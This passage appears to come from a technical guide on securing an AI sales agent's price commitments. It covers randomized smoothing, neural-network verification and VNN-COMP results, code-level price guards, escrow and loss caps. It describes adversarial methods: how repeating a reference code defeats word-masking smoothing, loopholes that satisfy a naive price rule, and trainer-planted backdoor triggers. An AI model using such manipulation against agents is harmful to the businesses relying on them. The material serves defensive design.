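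The loss of speed and accuracy is larger. Certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a standard image collection, took 110 seconds, while a plain majority vote over 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. With σ at 0.25, the classifier got 67% of photographs right, and 49% right with a radius of at least 0.5. With σ at 1, it got 44% right, and 12% right with a radius of at least 3. A radius of 1 covers turning one colour value in a photograph from black to full brightness, or changing 1,000 values by about 3% each. An adversary can also make the agent keep abstaining by pushing an input to a point where the vote is nearly tied.

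A certificate guarantees that nearby inputs get the same answer, but that answer may be wrong. Goodfellow's objection to robustness figures also applies to certified defences, because a buyer can start from an input where the majority answer is to sell at $50.

A better proof cannot extend the radius either. Cohen and colleagues show that for any larger move, some policy with the same M changes its answer.

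#### Smoothing a text message

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) sets out in general form how the guarantee depends on the noise and a matching measure of distance. For text, the agent could hide each word independently with probability 90% and measure distance by the number of changed words. If a buyer changes k words, the noise hides all of them with probability 0.9^k, and the policy sees what it would have seen without the change. This probability is 53% for six words and 48% for seven. So if the policy always gave the right answer to the original message, whichever words were hidden, changing up to six words can't change the majority answer.

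Smoothing would stop the usual attack on policy B. A buyer who quotes the reference 482913 once gets the $50 price in only 10% of the noisy copies, so the majority answer keeps the price floor. But if the buyer writes the reference seven times, at least one survives in 52% of the copies, and the agent sells at $50. The agent will also misunderstand most honest buyers, because it sees only one word in ten.

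### Proving the commitment for every input

Formal verification uses a network's weights to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated set. The set may be infinite, so the method can work even when there are too many inputs to list.

Consider a tiny pricing network with two inputs between 0 and 1, the buyer's urgency x and the order size y. It computes

h₁ = max(0, x + y)

h₂ = max(0, x − y)

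price = 102 + 2h₁ − 3h₂.

The verifier carries ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Over all inputs, h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1. The price is therefore at least 102 + 0 − 3 = $99, which isn't enough to prove a floor of $100. But that calculation combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, and no input produces both. The true minimum is $101, at x = 1 and y = 0.

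The verifier can get a tighter bound by splitting the inputs at x = 0.5. If x is at most 0.5, h₂ is at most 0.5, and the price is at least $100.50. If x is at least 0.5, h₁ is at least 0.5, and the price is at least $102 + $1 − $3 = $100. Together the two cases prove the floor for every possible buyer. The ranges may be wider than necessary, but they never leave out a price the network can produce. As *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, if the wider set satisfies a property, the network does too.

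Another way to tighten the ranges is to record which quantities vary together. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) gives an example with two inputs, one ranging from 0 to 2 and the other from 1 to 3, that share part of their variation. A layer doubles the first and subtracts the second. Using the ranges alone gives a result between −3 and 3, while using a zonotope, a shape that also represents the shared variation, gives −2 to 2.

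#### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Developers compare these programs at an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 programs and 30 sets. The table gives the results of the winner, α,β-CROWN, on five of those sets. A problem counts as solved if the program proved the property or found an input that violates it.

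| Networks | Parameters | Inputs covered by each problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Safety checks for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state of the system, with two to six measurements | 12 of 12 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | A box around the numerical codes of a sentence's rewordings | 1,080 of 1,080 |
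| Photograph classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Small changes to one photograph | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 per colour value to one image | 123 of 200 |

The 138 million parameters in the table are misleading for anyone who wants a guarantee over a whole reachable set, because those proofs cover only inputs close to single photographs. The controller problems are closer to what the seller needs because they cover every state, but their networks have at most about 4,000 parameters. The type of network also matters. The vision transformers were harder to verify than VGG16 despite being almost 2,000 times smaller, and language models are also transformers.

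Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That result deserves caution because the problem set leaves out cases with known violations, so it is unlikely to expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one such answer in the main part of the competition, including the winner, which gave one. A buyer should therefore ask for agreement between several verifiers, or for a proof that a separate program can check. Rounding errors in the running network can also invalidate a proof that has no margin, like the proof of the $100 figure in the second case above.

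A proof about the sentence classifiers can fall short of a guarantee about text, because the verifier starts from a list of numbers that a separate, unverified language model has computed from the sentence. Of the 1,080 properties, 662 were false, but the numbers that violate them may not correspond to any real sentence.

Ladner and Althoff (2026) write in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers for language models "do not scale yet to the full model". They verified properties of single layers in small models, for inputs close to those produced by synonymous versions of a given sentence. They also found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word in 21% of cases, so some properties people would like to prove are false.

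A seller who wants a proof in 2026 should therefore use a small network with a few numerical inputs for the pricing decision and a language model only for the conversation. A proof would also rule out a planted backdoor within the verified set. A trainer can use a digital signature to hide a trigger from testers, but a correct verifier will never prove that the trigger doesn't exist. It will run out of time instead, and whoever relies on the commitment can refuse any policy without a proof.

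### Moving the commitment out of the network

A price floor has a much simpler solution. The network proposes a price, and a few lines of ordinary code block any price below $100. Only this code can sign a sale, so w is zero for the stated rule whatever the buyer writes, even if the buyer has full knowledge of the network. Anyone can check the code by reading it. Freysa's owners could have protected its pot of money in a similar way, by giving the agent no power to release it.

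An escrow account does the same for a promise. The seller deposits the price of each order with a third party, which refunds the buyer if an independent inspector reports a fault. The seller's network has no part in that decision, so it can't refuse the refund. The seller can't use the deposit until the inspection is over, and there is still a risk that the inspector colludes with the seller.

The code enforces only what its author wrote. If the rule is "the number in the price field must be at least 100", all of these sales pass:

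| Sale that satisfies the rule | What the seller really gets per unit |
|---|---|
| $100, with a $5 rebate promised in a message | $95 |
| $100 per box, with two units in each box | $50 |
| $100, with a second unit free | $50 |
| $100, payable in ten years without interest | About $61 in today's money, at an interest rate of 5% |
| 100 yen | Less than $1 |

The seller can add a condition for each case, but a buyer who can write freely will look for a case the seller missed. Listing the few things the agent may grant and blocking everything else is safer. The code should also read the same record that the payment system executes. If it reads the network's summary of the deal instead, a buyer who can mislead the network can also mislead the code. The seller's terms should state that chat messages don't bind the seller, or a buyer may go to court with a message that promises $50.

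Even a perfect rule guarantees only that the network never sells below $100. A buyer who would have paid $130 can still search for a message that gets the network to accept $100, which costs the seller $30 a unit without breaking the rule. A strict rule also blocks sales that the seller would have wanted, such as damaged stock at $80. Nobody knows how to write a commitment like "never mislead a buyer" as a short program.

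### Capping the loss

When the seller can't prevent a breach, it can limit the loss. Policy B's $500,000 breach is a sale of 10,000 units. If the agent may sell only 100 units at a time without a person's approval, a breach costs $5,000.

The seller also needs a cap on total sales, because a buyer can place 100 orders that each stay within the per-sale cap and still cause the full $500,000 loss. For example, the seller might let the agent sell 1,000 units a day and have a person review the day's sales before the agent starts again. The loss before the first review is then at most $50,000 if the price falls to $50, and $100,000 if it falls to zero. These limits don't depend on any test, and they hold even if w is 1.

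The cap has to cover all buyers together, since one person can open many accounts. But a rival can then buy 1,000 units at the normal price each morning and leave the agent with nothing to sell for the rest of the day. The cap also depends on the review, because a reviewer who misses the breach restarts the agent and allows another day's losses.

A seller can back a promise by depositing a bond that pays customers if the seller breaks it. Suppose a refund is worth $200 and each proven refusal costs the seller $1,000 from the bond. Refusing saves the seller money only if fewer than one in five refused customers proves the breach, so the seller has little reason to steer its own agent into refusals. But a bond of $100,000 runs out after 100 claims. A seller with 5,000 faulty orders could refuse every refund, save $1 million and lose only $100,000, so the bond has to grow with the number of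 open orders.
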